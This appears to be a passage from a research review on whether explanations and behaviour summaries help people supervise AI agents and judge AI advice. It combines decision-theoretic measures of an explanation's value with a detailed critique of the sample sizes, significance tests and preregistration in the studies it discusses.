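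Suppose the agent errs in 10% of scenes, an uncorrected error scores −5, and a take-over scores −1 and always prevents the error. Never intervening averages 0.10 × (−5) = −0.50 per scene and always intervening averages −1.00, so R₀ is −0.50. If the ideal reasoner can tell from the scene exactly when the agent will err, she takes over only then and averages 0.10 × (−1) = −0.10, so R_X is −0.10.

Most real supervisors will fall somewhere between these two. If a supervisor takes over in a share H of the scenes where the agent would err and a share F of the others, her average cost per scene is

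0.10 × [5 × (1 − H) + 1 × H] + 0.90 × F = 0.50 − 0.40H + 0.90F.

| Supervisor | Errors caught (H) | Unnecessary take-overs (F) | Cost per scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never intervenes | 0% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Has no explanation | 50% | 10% | 0.39 |
| Has explanation A | 70% | 10% | 0.31 |
| Has explanation B | 70% | 25% | 0.445 |
| Intervenes perfectly | 100% | 0% | 0.10 |

Explanation B helps her catch more errors, but the overall result is worse than with no explanation. The agent does well in nine scenes out of ten, so even a modest rise in unnecessary take-overs does substantial harm. Catching an extra 20% of the errors is worthwhile only if F rises by less than nine percentage points. Her d′ also falls slightly with explanation B, from about 1.3 to 1.2, so she is more willing to step in but no better at telling errors from good behaviour.

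### Three values of an explanation

The *theoretical value* is the most that anyone could gain from using the information in each case:

R_X − R₀.

In the example, the theoretical value is 0.40. It depends only on the decision problem, so researchers can calculate it before they choose an explanation. If the agent made errors at random, with a 10% chance in every scene, the scene would not help predict them. The theoretical value would then be zero, and no summary could help people choose when to take over.

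The *human-complementary value* is the part of this gain that people do not already achieve:

R_X − R_A.

R_A is the score of an ideal reasoner who cannot see the case but knows what a supervisor decided about it without the explanation. When that supervisor takes over, the agent would have erred 36% of the time. Intervening improves the expected score when the risk of error is above 20%, so the ideal reasoner takes over too. When the supervisor leaves the agent alone, the risk is 6%, so the ideal reasoner also leaves it alone. R_A is therefore −0.39 and the human-complementary value is 0.29.

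R_A can be better than the person's own score. For example, a supervisor who caught half the agent's errors but also took over in 30% of the other scenes would score 0.57, which is worse than the 0.50 she would score by never intervening. The agent would have erred in only 16% of the scenes where she took over, so an ideal reasoner would disregard her decisions, never intervene, and score 0.50.

The *behavioural value* is the average gain that the explanation causes in real people's scores:

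B(with explanation) − B(without explanation).

The behavioural value of explanation A is 0.08, a fifth of the theoretical value. For explanation B it is −0.055. Researchers can estimate behavioural value only if some people decide without the explanation, preferably by random assignment. The driving study by Menkes and colleagues had no such group, so it does not give the behavioural value of either set of clips.

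The behavioural value can exceed the theoretical value. Suppose people without the explanation took over in every scene, at a loss of 1.00, and the explanation merely led them never to intervene. This would reduce their loss by 0.50, but telling them that the agent errs in one scene in ten might have done the same. Guo and colleagues regard such a result as a sign of poor task design.

### Deceptive reviews: agreeing more was enough

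In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) asked people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or invented. Half of the reviews came from TripAdvisor, and paid online workers had made up the rest. An AI that classified each review by weighting its words was right 87% of the time. In each version of the experiment, 80 participants judged 20 reviews each.

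| What people saw with the review | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| The AI's answer | 61.9% |
| The AI's answer and two similar reviews, one genuine and one invented | 69.7% |
| The AI's answer and a heatmap of the ten words with most weight | 72.5% |
| The AI's answer and a statement that it was about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Guo and colleagues estimated that, compared with seeing only the AI's answer, the heatmap had a behavioural value of 10 percentage points (95% interval 7 to 13) and the similar reviews had a value of 8 points (4 to 11). These gains are large, but Lai and Tan had also shown one group a heatmap that highlighted words at random, and its value was 7 points (3 to 10).

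Random highlighting can hardly have taught anyone how to recognise an invented review. It seems to have worked by making people agree with the AI. Participants followed the AI's answer 73.4% of the time with random highlighting and 78.7% with the real heatmap. If a person follows a share t of the AI's answers without regard to whether they are right, her accuracy is

0.87t + 0.13(1 − t).

With t at 78.7%, this gives 71.2%. People with the real heatmap were right 72.5% of the time, barely better than if they had followed the same share of answers at random. Lai and Tan found that people in every group followed correct answers somewhat more often than wrong ones, but the difference was not significant with the real heatmap.

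If overriding the AI counts as an intervention, the explanations helped mainly by discouraging unnecessary interventions. That was useful because people were little better than chance without help, while the AI was usually right. People would have done better still by never overriding the AI. Encouraging them to agree with it would do harm if it were wrong more often than right.

People in Lai and Tan's experiment were easily influenced. They followed the AI more when told it was 50% accurate than when given no figure, although an AI that is right half the time is useless for a choice between two options. Adding that it was "correct 5 out of 10 times" removed most of this effect.

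A group shown a random explanation therefore helps researchers tell whether people learn from an explanation's content or just respond to its presence. Here, the gain from the real heatmap was about three points larger than the gain from the random one, and the intervals for the two gains overlap.

### Sentiment: little left to explain

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge whether 50 reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, a task they could already do. Each group had about 100 people. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI would be right 84% of the time, close to people's own accuracy. They paid participants for each correct answer, plus a bonus for getting more than 90% right, which nobody could earn just by copying the AI.

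The comparison group saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Other groups also saw highlighted words supporting either the AI's answer alone or each of the two possible answers. An adaptive version highlighted support for both answers only when the AI was unsure. One group saw adaptive explanations in which a researcher had chosen the passages, because poor highlighting might have limited the benefit.

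None of these explanations made people significantly more accurate than seeing only the AI's answer and confidence. For beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% with the answer and confidence, and 88% when highlighted words for the AI's answer were added. These highlights tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. For book reviews, the highlights helped somewhat when the AI was wrong, perhaps because its mistakes were easier to recognise.

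People liked the better-chosen passages even though they did not judge more accurately with them. For beer reviews, 70% of those who saw these passages said the AI's help was useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its answer and confidence.

In the reanalysis, the behavioural values ranged from −2 to +1 percentage points. Highlighting both sides of the beer reviews seems to have done slight harm, with an interval from −3 to −1. The other results were close to zero.

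Guo and colleagues argue that a researcher could have predicted this before showing anyone an explanation. She would start with people's decisions without the explanation and calculate how much an ideal reasoner would gain by seeing the explanation as well:

R_(A and Z) − R_A,

where Z is the explanation. This gain was about zero for every explanation of the sentiment reviews except the highlights for the AI's answer on books. For the deceptive reviews, the heatmaps and similar reviews supplied between 26% and 39% of the human-complementary value. People's decisions there had captured only about a fifth of the theoretical value, so they had much more to learn.

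The tasks might differ because someone who reads that a beer was terrible does not need a highlight to know that the reviewer disliked it, whereas few people know which words are common in invented hotel reviews. One of Lai and Tan's participants noticed that an invented practice review used "my" and "I" a lot, and looked for the same pattern in the others.

However, this is weak evidence that the method can predict which explanations will work. Guo and colleagues knew the results of both experiments beforehand, and the experiments differ in many ways besides the information people lacked. Their account also does not easily explain why the random heatmap produced about seven of the ten points that the real one did.

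The estimates are also approximate. Every review is unique, so a reasoner who had memorised the data would know every answer. To avoid this, Guo and colleagues grouped similar reviews and checked that the results held on reviews they had set aside. They warn that an ideal reasoner who sees only these groups may score lower than a person who sees the original cases. Participants in both experiments read the full reviews, so they could have scored higher than the calculated R_X.

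The method can also suggest that an explanation contains the information people need but that they aren't using it. In another test, Guo and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can describe, to help judges decide whether a model had been trained on toxic comments. Three features supplied nearly all the available information but improved accuracy by only two points, while five improved it by four. A language model simulated the judges, so the test shows how to diagnose this problem but not how people would behave.

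### Why an ideal reasoner gains nothing from an explanation

Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation computed from the case and the AI's prediction has no value for an ideal reasoner who already has both. If Ŷ is the prediction, then

R_(X, Ŷ and Z) = R_(X and Ŷ).

The proof uses a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell. Roughly, if one piece of information can be produced from another without knowing the answer, it cannot support better decisions than the original. A heatmap depends only on the review and the AI's workings, so if the ideal reasoner already has the review and the prediction, seeing the heatmap does not change her estimate of whether the review is genuine. If she can see everything the AI used, its prediction adds nothing either.

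Explanations still help people who fall short of the ideal. A person might overlook an informative word, or notice it but not know what it implies. She might have good beliefs about the case but choose badly. An explanation can make it easier to find what matters, or help her judge whether to accept the prediction.

The result also holds only if the person can see the case. In the study by He and colleagues, participants judged an AI's answer about a picture they could not see, so an explanation could have given even an ideal reasoner new information. Someone who checks a web agent's answer without opening the pages it used is in a similar position.

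### Where behaviour summaries differ

The proof cannot show that behaviour summaries would be useless to someone who reasons perfectly but has never seen the agent. Its ideal reasoner knows how often the agent errs in every situation before she sees any explanation, so she already knows what a set of clips is supposed to teach, such as that the highway car drives badly in the left lane.

Clips of earlier driving are not computed from the scene in front of her, either. They are evidence about the agent. If e is the summary, its value to a perfect reasoner who is still uncertain about the agent is

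E[max over a of E[u(a, s) | x, e]] − E[max over a of E[u(a, s) | x]],

where the outer averages also cover everything she does not yet know about the agent.

Suppose the earlier agent, which errs in 10% of scenes, faces ten equally common kinds of scene. It always errs in one kind and never in the others, but the supervisor doesn't know which. As far as she can tell, every scene carries a 10% risk of error, so she never takes over, and her expected loss is 0.50. The ideal reasoner in the proof knows which kind it is and has an expected loss of 0.10.

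Now suppose the supervisor watches five clips, each showing a different kind of scene picked at random. Half the time, one of them shows the fault, and her expected loss falls to 0.10. Otherwise, the fault must be in one of the other five kinds, each with a risk of 20%. At that risk, taking over and leaving the agent alone have the same expected loss, so hers stays at 0.50. Overall, the clips reduce her expected loss by 0.20, to 0.30, even though she reasons perfectly. Clips that always showed the fault would reduce it by 0.40.

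The theoretical value is therefore still a useful upper limit on how much a summary can help, because even a supervisor who has learnt everything about the agent cannot do better than R_X with what she can see of the road. The behavioural value also needs no change, because researchers can compare people who saw the clips with people who did not.

Guo and colleagues partly recognise this, noting that a statement of the AI's overall accuracy, which is the same for every case, may help people make better use of what they know. They also point out that someone who doesn't know how an AI's predictions relate to the right answers has no basis for judging an explanation of one prediction. A behaviour summary could supply that background and might make later explanations of single actions more useful.

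### The average across 106 experiments

Two experiments cannot show how often explanations help. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Many experiments had several groups or measures, so they gave 370 effect sizes, of which 142 (38%) came from comparisons involving an explanation. Guo and colleagues mistakenly describe the 370 effect sizes as separate studies, about half of them with explanations.

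On average, people with an AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). Explanations made little difference to either comparison:

| | With an explanation | Without an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Number of effect sizes | 142 | 228 |
| Compared with people alone | 0.62 (0.51 to 0.73) | 0.65 (0.52 to 0.78) |
| Compared with the better of the two | −0.25 (−0.43 to −0.06) | −0.21 (−0.41 to −0.01) |

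Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may wish to give explanations less attention. This goes further than the evidence. The table compares experiments that included explanations with experiments that did not, and these may also differ in their tasks, participants and AI systems, so it does not give the behavioural value of an explanation. If researchers tend to add explanations to harder tasks, for example, the comparison could hide a real benefit. The results also varied greatly between experiments, so an average near zero is compatible with explanations that help in some tasks and do harm in others.

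Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered much more. When people were better, people and AI together did better than people alone (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's alone (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments in the review, people identified birds with 81% accuracy and an AI with 73%, and together they reached 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 69%. This may be because people who are good at a task are also better at recognising when the AI is wrong.

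In more than 95% of the systems in the review, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. This is more like reviewing an agent's finished work than deciding when to intervene. Many of the experiments also measured overall accuracy, which counts all mistakes equally. Vaccaro and colleagues note that people may be worth including, even if they lower average accuracy, when they prevent rare but very serious errors.

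### Whether an explanation must let people check the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations of an AI's advice so often fail because an explanation helps with a single decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the advice. If an AI says a maze has a way out and draws the path, anyone can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. But a list of the words that most influenced an AI's verdict on a hotel review does not let the reader check the verdict.

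Whether a person can use an explanation to check the AI's answer also depends on the question. If the question is which of three exits is closest, a path to one exit is not enough, because she would still have to find paths to the other two. Paths to all three would let her compare them. Even in the simple maze, a faulty path shows only that the AI has not found a way out, and there may still be one.

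Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from earlier studies. In the five where they judge that the explanation allowed verification, people and AI together outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. In 21 of the others, the combination did not outperform both. In the remaining three, including two from Bansal and colleagues, it did, but people shown only the AI's answer and confidence did just as well. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld knew the results when they judged which explanations allowed verification, and that judgement can be difficult because cases fall on a spectrum.

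Guo and colleagues object that an explanation can help without revealing whether the answer is right. Its usefulness depends on how the explanation, the prediction and the case are related. If an AI is usually wrong when it relies on the length of a review, a heatmap showing that it did so gives the reader a good reason to doubt the answer, even though she still cannot verify it.

Fok and Weld accept that explanations sometimes expose bad reasoning, as when an AI diagnoses lung cancer from a mark outside the lung. But they think such cases are rare, because an AI can be wrong for a plausible reason or right for a bad one. So the disagreement is partly about how often people can use these clues, which the proof does not address.

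The two sides also measure success differently. Guo and colleagues count an explanation as helpful if people do better with it than without it, and Lai and Tan's heatmaps met that standard. Fok and Weld want people and AI together to do better than either alone. The heatmaps failed that test because the AI was far more accurate than the people who used them. A developer who must keep a person in charge may care about the first standard, but one who could let the agent run unsupervised should care about the second.

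People may still miss errors when they are able to check an answer. In the third Magentic-UI study, links to evidence did not lead participants to reject more wrong answers. Fok and Weld's argument is about how easily a person can verify an answer and doesn't address whether she will make the effort.

Their argument also leaves room for behaviour summaries, which they do not discuss. They describe photographers who usually trust a camera's automatic exposure but override it in snow, where they know it tends to fail. These photographers can do this without verifying each setting because they have learnt to recognise the scenes where the camera goes wrong. A driver who has learnt about the left lane could do the same.

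## Sample sizes and significance tests

The best evidence that clips can teach a supervisor where an agent drives badly comes from an experiment by Menkes and colleagues with 160 people, which gave a p-value of 0.02. They report few other statistical details, but their figures are enough to estimate how large the effect might be and how likely it is to replicate.

### What 80 people per group can detect

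Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. With two groups of n people each and a two-sided test, the smallest effect that a study has 80% power to detect is about

d = 2.8 × √(2 / n).

The 2.8 is measured in standard errors, and a standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. A difference must reach 1.96 standard errors to be significant, and a further 0.84 lets it do so four times in five. Menkes and colleagues don't give their group sizes, but if the 160 people split evenly, n is 80 and d is 0.44. The experiment would probably have missed an effect half that size.

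If the test was two-sided and used one score per person, a p-value of 0.02 means that the groups differed by 2.33 standard errors. That makes d about 0.37, with a 95% interval from 0.06 to 0.68. If people also got about 60% of the questions right and their five answers were independent, the better clips would have added 0.4 of a correct answer out of five, with a 95% interval from less than 0.1 to about 0.75.

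If the true effect is 0.37, an identical experiment would have about a 64% chance of reaching significance at the 0.05 level. If the original test was one-sided, the estimated effect falls to 0.32 and the chance to 54%.

Critics object to calculating a finished study's power from its own result. Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) correctly replies that a repeat of the same size has the same power as the original, so an estimate good enough for planning the repeat is good enough for judging the original. In this case the estimate is poor for both purposes, because the chance of a successful repeat runs from 7% to 99% across the 95% interval for d.

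Significant results from small studies also tend to overestimate the effect. With 80 people per group, a difference must reach d = 0.31 to be significant. If the true effect were 0.2, only about a quarter of such experiments would find it, and those that did would estimate it at 0.40 on average, twice its true size. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) cites a real example, a large project that repeated published psychology studies. Of the original studies, 97% had significant results, compared with 36% of the repeats, and the effects in the repeats were about half as large.

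An effect of 0.37 would be unusually large for an explanation. Haag's (2026) meta-analysis of explainable AI (XAI), *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies of people making decisions with AI advice. Adding an explanation to the advice improved decisions by an average of 0.09 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.16. The gain was 0.05 and not significant in studies with a low risk of bias, and 0.28 in those with a high risk. Detecting a gain of 0.09 with 80% power would take about 1,940 people per group. An experiment with 80 people per group would detect it 9% of the time.

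Clips of a driving agent may well do better than 0.09, since people can learn things about the agent from them that they could not work out from the scene. The driving study also compared good clips with bad ones, which should give a larger difference than comparing good clips with none. Still, 0.09 is a reason not to plan the next experiment around 0.37.

### Several choices from the same person

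In the update study, Solomon compared groups with the Mann-Whitney test, which pairs every result in one group with every result in the other and counts how often the first is higher, with ties counting as half. With one result per person, the 62 people in the same-board group and the 73 in the contrast group would give 62 × 73 = 4,526 pairs. The reported count for choices across boards is 24,771, so the test must have treated each choice as a separate result.

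This matters because standard tests assume that results are independent, as Singmann and Kellen (2019), in *An Introduction to Mixed Models for Experimental Psychology*, point out. Someone who is good at judging updates will tend to judge several of them correctly. Her second choice therefore tells researchers less about the clips than a choice by a new person would. The usual correction is the *design effect*,

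1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of choices per person and ρ measures how alike one person's choices are. If ρ is 0, a person's choices are no more alike than those of strangers, and if it is 1, she is always right or always wrong. With five choices per person and a ρ of 0.2, the design effect is 1.8, so 310 choices from 62 people carry as much information as 172 independent ones.

To correct a p-value, one converts it to standard errors, divides by the square root of the design effect and converts back. A two-sided p of 0.003 is 2.97 standard errors. Dividing by √1.8 gives 2.21, or a p-value of about 0.03. The same steps give the rest of this table for the two comparisons between the contrast and same-board groups:

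| Assumption | Design effect | Better choices across boards with contrast clips | Better local choices with same-board clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent choices (as reported) | 1.0 | p = 0.003 | p = 0.04 |
| 3 choices each, ρ = 0.2 | 1.4 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.08 |
| 5 choices each, ρ = 0.2 | 1.8 | p = 0.03 | p = 0.13 |
| 5 choices each, ρ = 0.4 | 2.6 | p = 0.07 | p = 0.20 |

The row with three choices is probably closest to what happened. If everyone had contributed five, there would have been 113,150 pairs, and a count of 24,771 would imply a very large difference and a p-value far below 0.003. The count and p-value fit about three choices per person, though Solomon does not say why the others would be missing. The value of ρ is a guess, but under most reasonable guesses the advantage of contrast clips across boards remains, while the local advantage of same-board clips becomes doubtful.

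The driving study could have the same problem, because Menkes and colleagues do not say whether their test counted each person or each answer as one observation. If they treated all 800 scored answers as independent, correcting for a ρ of 0.2 would raise their p-value from 0.02 to about 0.08.

Averaging each person's choices into one score would solve the problem simply, but it would give someone with one usable choice the same weight as someone with five. A *mixed-effects model* handles this better by estimating the differences between people along with the effect of the clips. For the update study, it could be

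log odds of a correct choice = β₀ + β₁ × contrast + u(person) + v(pair of agents).

*Contrast* is 1 for people who saw contrast clips and 0 for people who saw same-board clips. If β₀ is 0.41, a typical person in the same-board group is right 60% of the time, and a β₁ of 0.69 would double the odds, raising this to 75%. The term u accounts for some people being better judges than others, and v accounts for some updates being easier to judge. Including v is worthwhile because the study's six agents allow only 30 different updates, so many participants judged the same ones. Solomon has put the data online, so anyone could fit this model and replace the guess about ρ with an estimate.

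### One-sided tests and many comparisons

Each participant decided only once whether to let the agent play the final game, so repeated choices do not distort the tests of delegation. However, these tests are one-sided, which is a weakness. Two-sided tests comparing the contrast group with the random-board, same-board and notice-only groups would roughly double the p-values, from 0.02, 0.068 and 0.078 to 0.04, 0.14 and 0.16.

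A one-sided test is fair if the researchers chose the direction beforehand and would treat an effect in the opposite direction as a null result. Such a test is hard to justify for delegation. Solomon's hypothesis was that contrast clips would lead to better-calibrated trust and more *effective* delegation, which could mean less delegation if many of the agents were worse than their users. Participants did rate the agents below themselves, so a fall in delegation would have been worth reporting.

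Running three tests also increases the chance of a false positive. Holm's method corrects for this by multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first result that is no longer significant. The smallest p-value for delegation becomes 0.02 × 3 = 0.06, so none of the three results remains significant, even with one-sided tests.

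The paper reports 18 p-values and mentions no correction for multiple testing. If none of the effects were real and the tests were independent, there would be a 60% chance of at least one significant result. Applying Holm's method to all 18 leaves seven significant, or five after also allowing for each person making three choices, with a ρ of 0.2. Correcting across all 18 is rather strict, because the tests address several different questions. The contrast group's better judgement of harmful updates still passes, since allowing for repeated choices raises its p-value from 0.0002 to about 0.002, below the required 0.0036. This is the most reliable of the paper's comparisons between contrast and same-board clips.

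### A result in one group only

The contrast group was the only one in which people who delegated had significantly better agents than those who did not (p = 0.006). This doesn't show that contrast clips made people better at knowing when to delegate, because a significant result and a non-significant one can come from nearly equal effects.

In the contrast group, a person who delegated had a better agent than one who did not about 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The p-value implies a standard error of about 6 points. Suppose the figure in the same-board group was 60%, with a standard error of 7 points because fewer people delegated. That would not be significantly different from chance (p = 0.15). But the two groups would differ by only 6 points, with a standard error of about 9, so there would be no evidence of a difference between them (p = 0.5).

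In Huang and colleagues' early driving experiment, only the group that had seen critical states distinguished significantly between the two drivers. Each group had 20 people, so this is weak evidence that the groups differed.

The right test compares the two differences directly, and it needs many more people. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), researchers expected people to object more to AI-run political outreach, by 0.35 points on a rating scale when it was informational and 0.75 points when it was persuasive. They planned for 450 people in each of four groups, which gave them 90% power to detect that the second difference was larger than the first and more than 98% power to detect either difference by itself.

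### Two more correct answers out of 48

In the last of the web-agent studies, 12 people judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new interface and 35 of 48 with the original display. Assuming the judgements are independent, the 95% interval for the change in accuracy is from 13 percentage points worse to 21 points better, so the result is consistent with the new interface making people either much less accurate or much more accurate.

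Researchers would need about 1,700 independent judgements with each display to detect a rise from 73% to 77% with 80% power. That is about 425 people, each judging four answers with each display. With 48 judgements, the study had 80% power only for a rise to about 93%, and an 8% chance of detecting a gain of the size it observed.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues acknowledge the low power and report effect sizes with intervals instead of p-values. This is sensible, because readers could easily take "p > 0.05" to mean that the interface made no difference. They describe these measures as independent of sample size, which is true of effect sizes but not of intervals, which are wider when the sample is small.

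Their most worrying result, that people who accepted a wrong answer were more confident with the new interface, needs further caution. The calculation treats the 11 judgements with each interface as independent, although they came from 12 people who each judged two wrong answers per interface. It also compares only the judgements in which people accepted a wrong answer. If the new interface led the most hesitant people to reject a wrong answer they would otherwise have accepted, average confidence among the remaining mistakes would rise even if nobody became more confident. This is less likely because there were 11 mistakes with each interface, but different people could have made them.

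### One dangerous command per person

Anthropic's trial was large enough to give a good estimate of the overall detection rate, 13.6%. Comparing two ways of describing the command would be harder, because each of the 1,053 testers made only one decision about a dangerous command:

| Improvement in the share who block the command | People needed per group (80% power) |
|---|---|
| 13.6% to 16% | about 3,400 |
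| 13.6% to 20% | about 530 |
| 5% to 10%, after 50 or more requests | about 430 |

A trial of the same size, split in two, could therefore barely detect a rise to 20%. The last row is harder than it looks because it counts only testers who get through 50 requests first. Anthropic does not say how many did. If 100 did, five of them blocked the command, and the 95% interval for the late detection rate would run from about 2% to 11%, still clearly below the 17% found early in a session.

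An experiment on rare errors has to keep them rare, because a tester who notices one dangerous command will look out for the next, and the study would gradually turn into a test of people who expect danger. This makes the experiment more expensive, since showing each tester several dangerous commands would reduce the number of testers needed. With a ρ of 0.2, two commands per person would provide as much information as 1.67 people with one command each.

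### One set of clips per group

All these calculations treat participants as a sample from a larger population. The clips are a sample too, and the driving study may have included only one high-scoring set and one low-scoring set.

Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017) explain the problem with more familiar examples in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*. A memory researcher wants conclusions that apply to other words as well as to other people. Someone comparing two treatments for depression wants conclusions that apply to other therapists. If researchers ignore differences among the words or therapists in their analysis, they will too often find significant effects that disappear with new words or therapists.

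For the driving study, suppose that people who watch the same summary vary in their results with a standard deviation of 1, and that summaries with the same score differ in how much they help, with a variance of s². With k summaries and n people per group, the standard error of the difference between groups is

√(2 × (s²/k + 1/n)).

Adding people shrinks only the second term. An ordinary test leaves out the first term altogether. If s² is 0.05, so that two equally scored summaries typically differ by a modest amount, the consequences are severe:

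| Summaries per group | People per group | True standard error | Standard error in an ordinary test | "Significant" results when the score makes no difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 38% |
| 1 | 800 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 76% |
| 20 | 80 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 7% |

With one summary per group, a larger study is *more* likely to mislead, because it measures the peculiarities of two particular sets of clips more precisely. If s² were 0.05, the observed d of 0.37 would be only about one true standard error from zero (p = 0.3). That value is invented, and the real s² could be much smaller, but it cannot be estimated from the data if each group saw a single summary.

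When a study uses many summaries, the mixed-effects model needs a term for the summary as well as one for the person. Researchers also have to allow for variation between summaries when they plan the sample. *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* points out that ordinary power calculations assume that the materials add no random variation. The driving study's estimate of 80% power to detect an effect of 0.44 is therefore too optimistic if the conclusion is meant to be about the score.

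It also changes what counts as a successful replication. Another 160 people watching the same ten drives might well produce the same result, and the 64% estimate applies to that kind of replication. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* argues that researchers should draw new materials as well as new participants, and often more of them than the original study used.

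The coding trial may have a milder version of the problem. Anthropic does not say how many different dangerous commands it used. If it used only a few, the 13.6% measures how people respond to those commands, and more testers would not make it a better estimate for other commands.

### How researchers choose their samples

Small samples and missing details are common in research on explanations. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2023) examined 220 papers with user studies published between 2012 and 2022. In 194 (88%), the researchers gave no reason for their sample size. Of the 126 purely quantitative papers, 111 reported no power analysis. Describing the work as preliminary or exploratory might have excused the omission, but only 11 of the 220 papers did so.

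Even so, 150 of the papers drew conclusions about people or users in general. One such conclusion was that human users prefer explanations of a policy to explanations of single actions. Papers that justified their sample size tended to have larger samples, though the relationship was weak.

More recent reviews describe problems that a bigger sample would not solve. Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, analysed 607 explainable-AI papers with user studies and found that most did not compare their explanations with a baseline or with placebo explanations, such as the random heatmaps that Lai and Tan used. According to *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025), the great majority of explainable-AI papers make claims about human understanding without testing them on people. It cites an earlier survey in which 17 of 25 papers on explaining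 reinforcement learning had no user testing. The driving and update studies are better than most of their field by that standard.

Some newer studies plan their sample sizes. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) reports a calculation requiring 53 people in each of six groups. It recruited 320 and analysed accuracy with a mixed-effects model. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) gives a separate calculation for each kind of analysis, the largest requiring 286 people.

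These plans give a large enough sample only if the true effect is at least as large as the assumed one, and both studies assumed a medium effect. For two groups, the value used in *Explanation Navigator* corresponds to a d of 0.5, more than five times Haag's average for adding an explanation to AI advice. These effects are not quite comparable, because *Explanation Navigator* measured how well people understood explanations, which may be easier to improve than their decisions. But a decision study planned with the same assumption would have little chance of detecting a typical effect, even though the researcher could still report a power of 80%.

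A more cautious approach is to choose the smallest effect that would matter. Brysbaert (2019), in *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*, suggests a d of 0.4 as a first estimate for psychology, which requires about 100 people per group. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) planned for 0.35, which required 130 per group, and recruited 150 to allow for technical problems. For supervising an agent, the smallest effect that matters depends on the consequences of a missed error. If a missed error could destroy a week's work, a small improvement in detection may be well worth the effort, and the study has to be large enough to find it.

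### Deciding on the analysis in advance

Many of the doubts about these results come from choices that researchers could have made either way, such as whether to use a one-sided or two-sided test, whether to treat each person or each choice as one observation, and whom to exclude. Each option may be reasonable, but researchers who try several and report the best will find significant results too often. *Preregistration* prevents this by having researchers publish their hypotheses, methods and planned analysis before they collect data, so that readers can tell a planned test from one chosen afterwards. Neither Menkes and colleagues nor Solomon mentions preregistration.

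A published plan would have been especially useful for Solomon's tests of delegation, because it could have shown that their direction was chosen beforehand. It could also have settled whom to exclude. Solomon excluded 28 of its 308 recruits, leaving groups of 62 to 76 people. Such sizes are unremarkable if each person was assigned separately at random. But if the study assigned 77 people to each group, the exclusions removed 15 from the same-board group and only one from the random-board group. Chance would rarely produce such an imbalance, and the remaining groups might then have differed in more than the clips they saw. Reporting how many people started in each group would show whether the exclusions were this uneven.

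Preregistration is still uncommon in this field. When Haag rated earlier studies for risk of bias, so many lacked a preregistered plan that those with no other fault still counted as low-risk. Following a plan perfectly does not fix a flawed analysis or design, because researchers can preregister a test that counts every choice as independent or an experiment with only one summary per group.

Clear reporting would also help, and it takes almost no effort. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, recommends stating how many people were in each group, exactly which test the researchers used and how they checked its assumptions. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a checklist for AI evaluations, also includes how researchers handled multiple comparisons and results that depend on one another. The driving study could give each group's average and spread, the name of the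 test and the number of different summaries in two sentences, which would remove most of the assumptions readers need to make to interpret its p-value.
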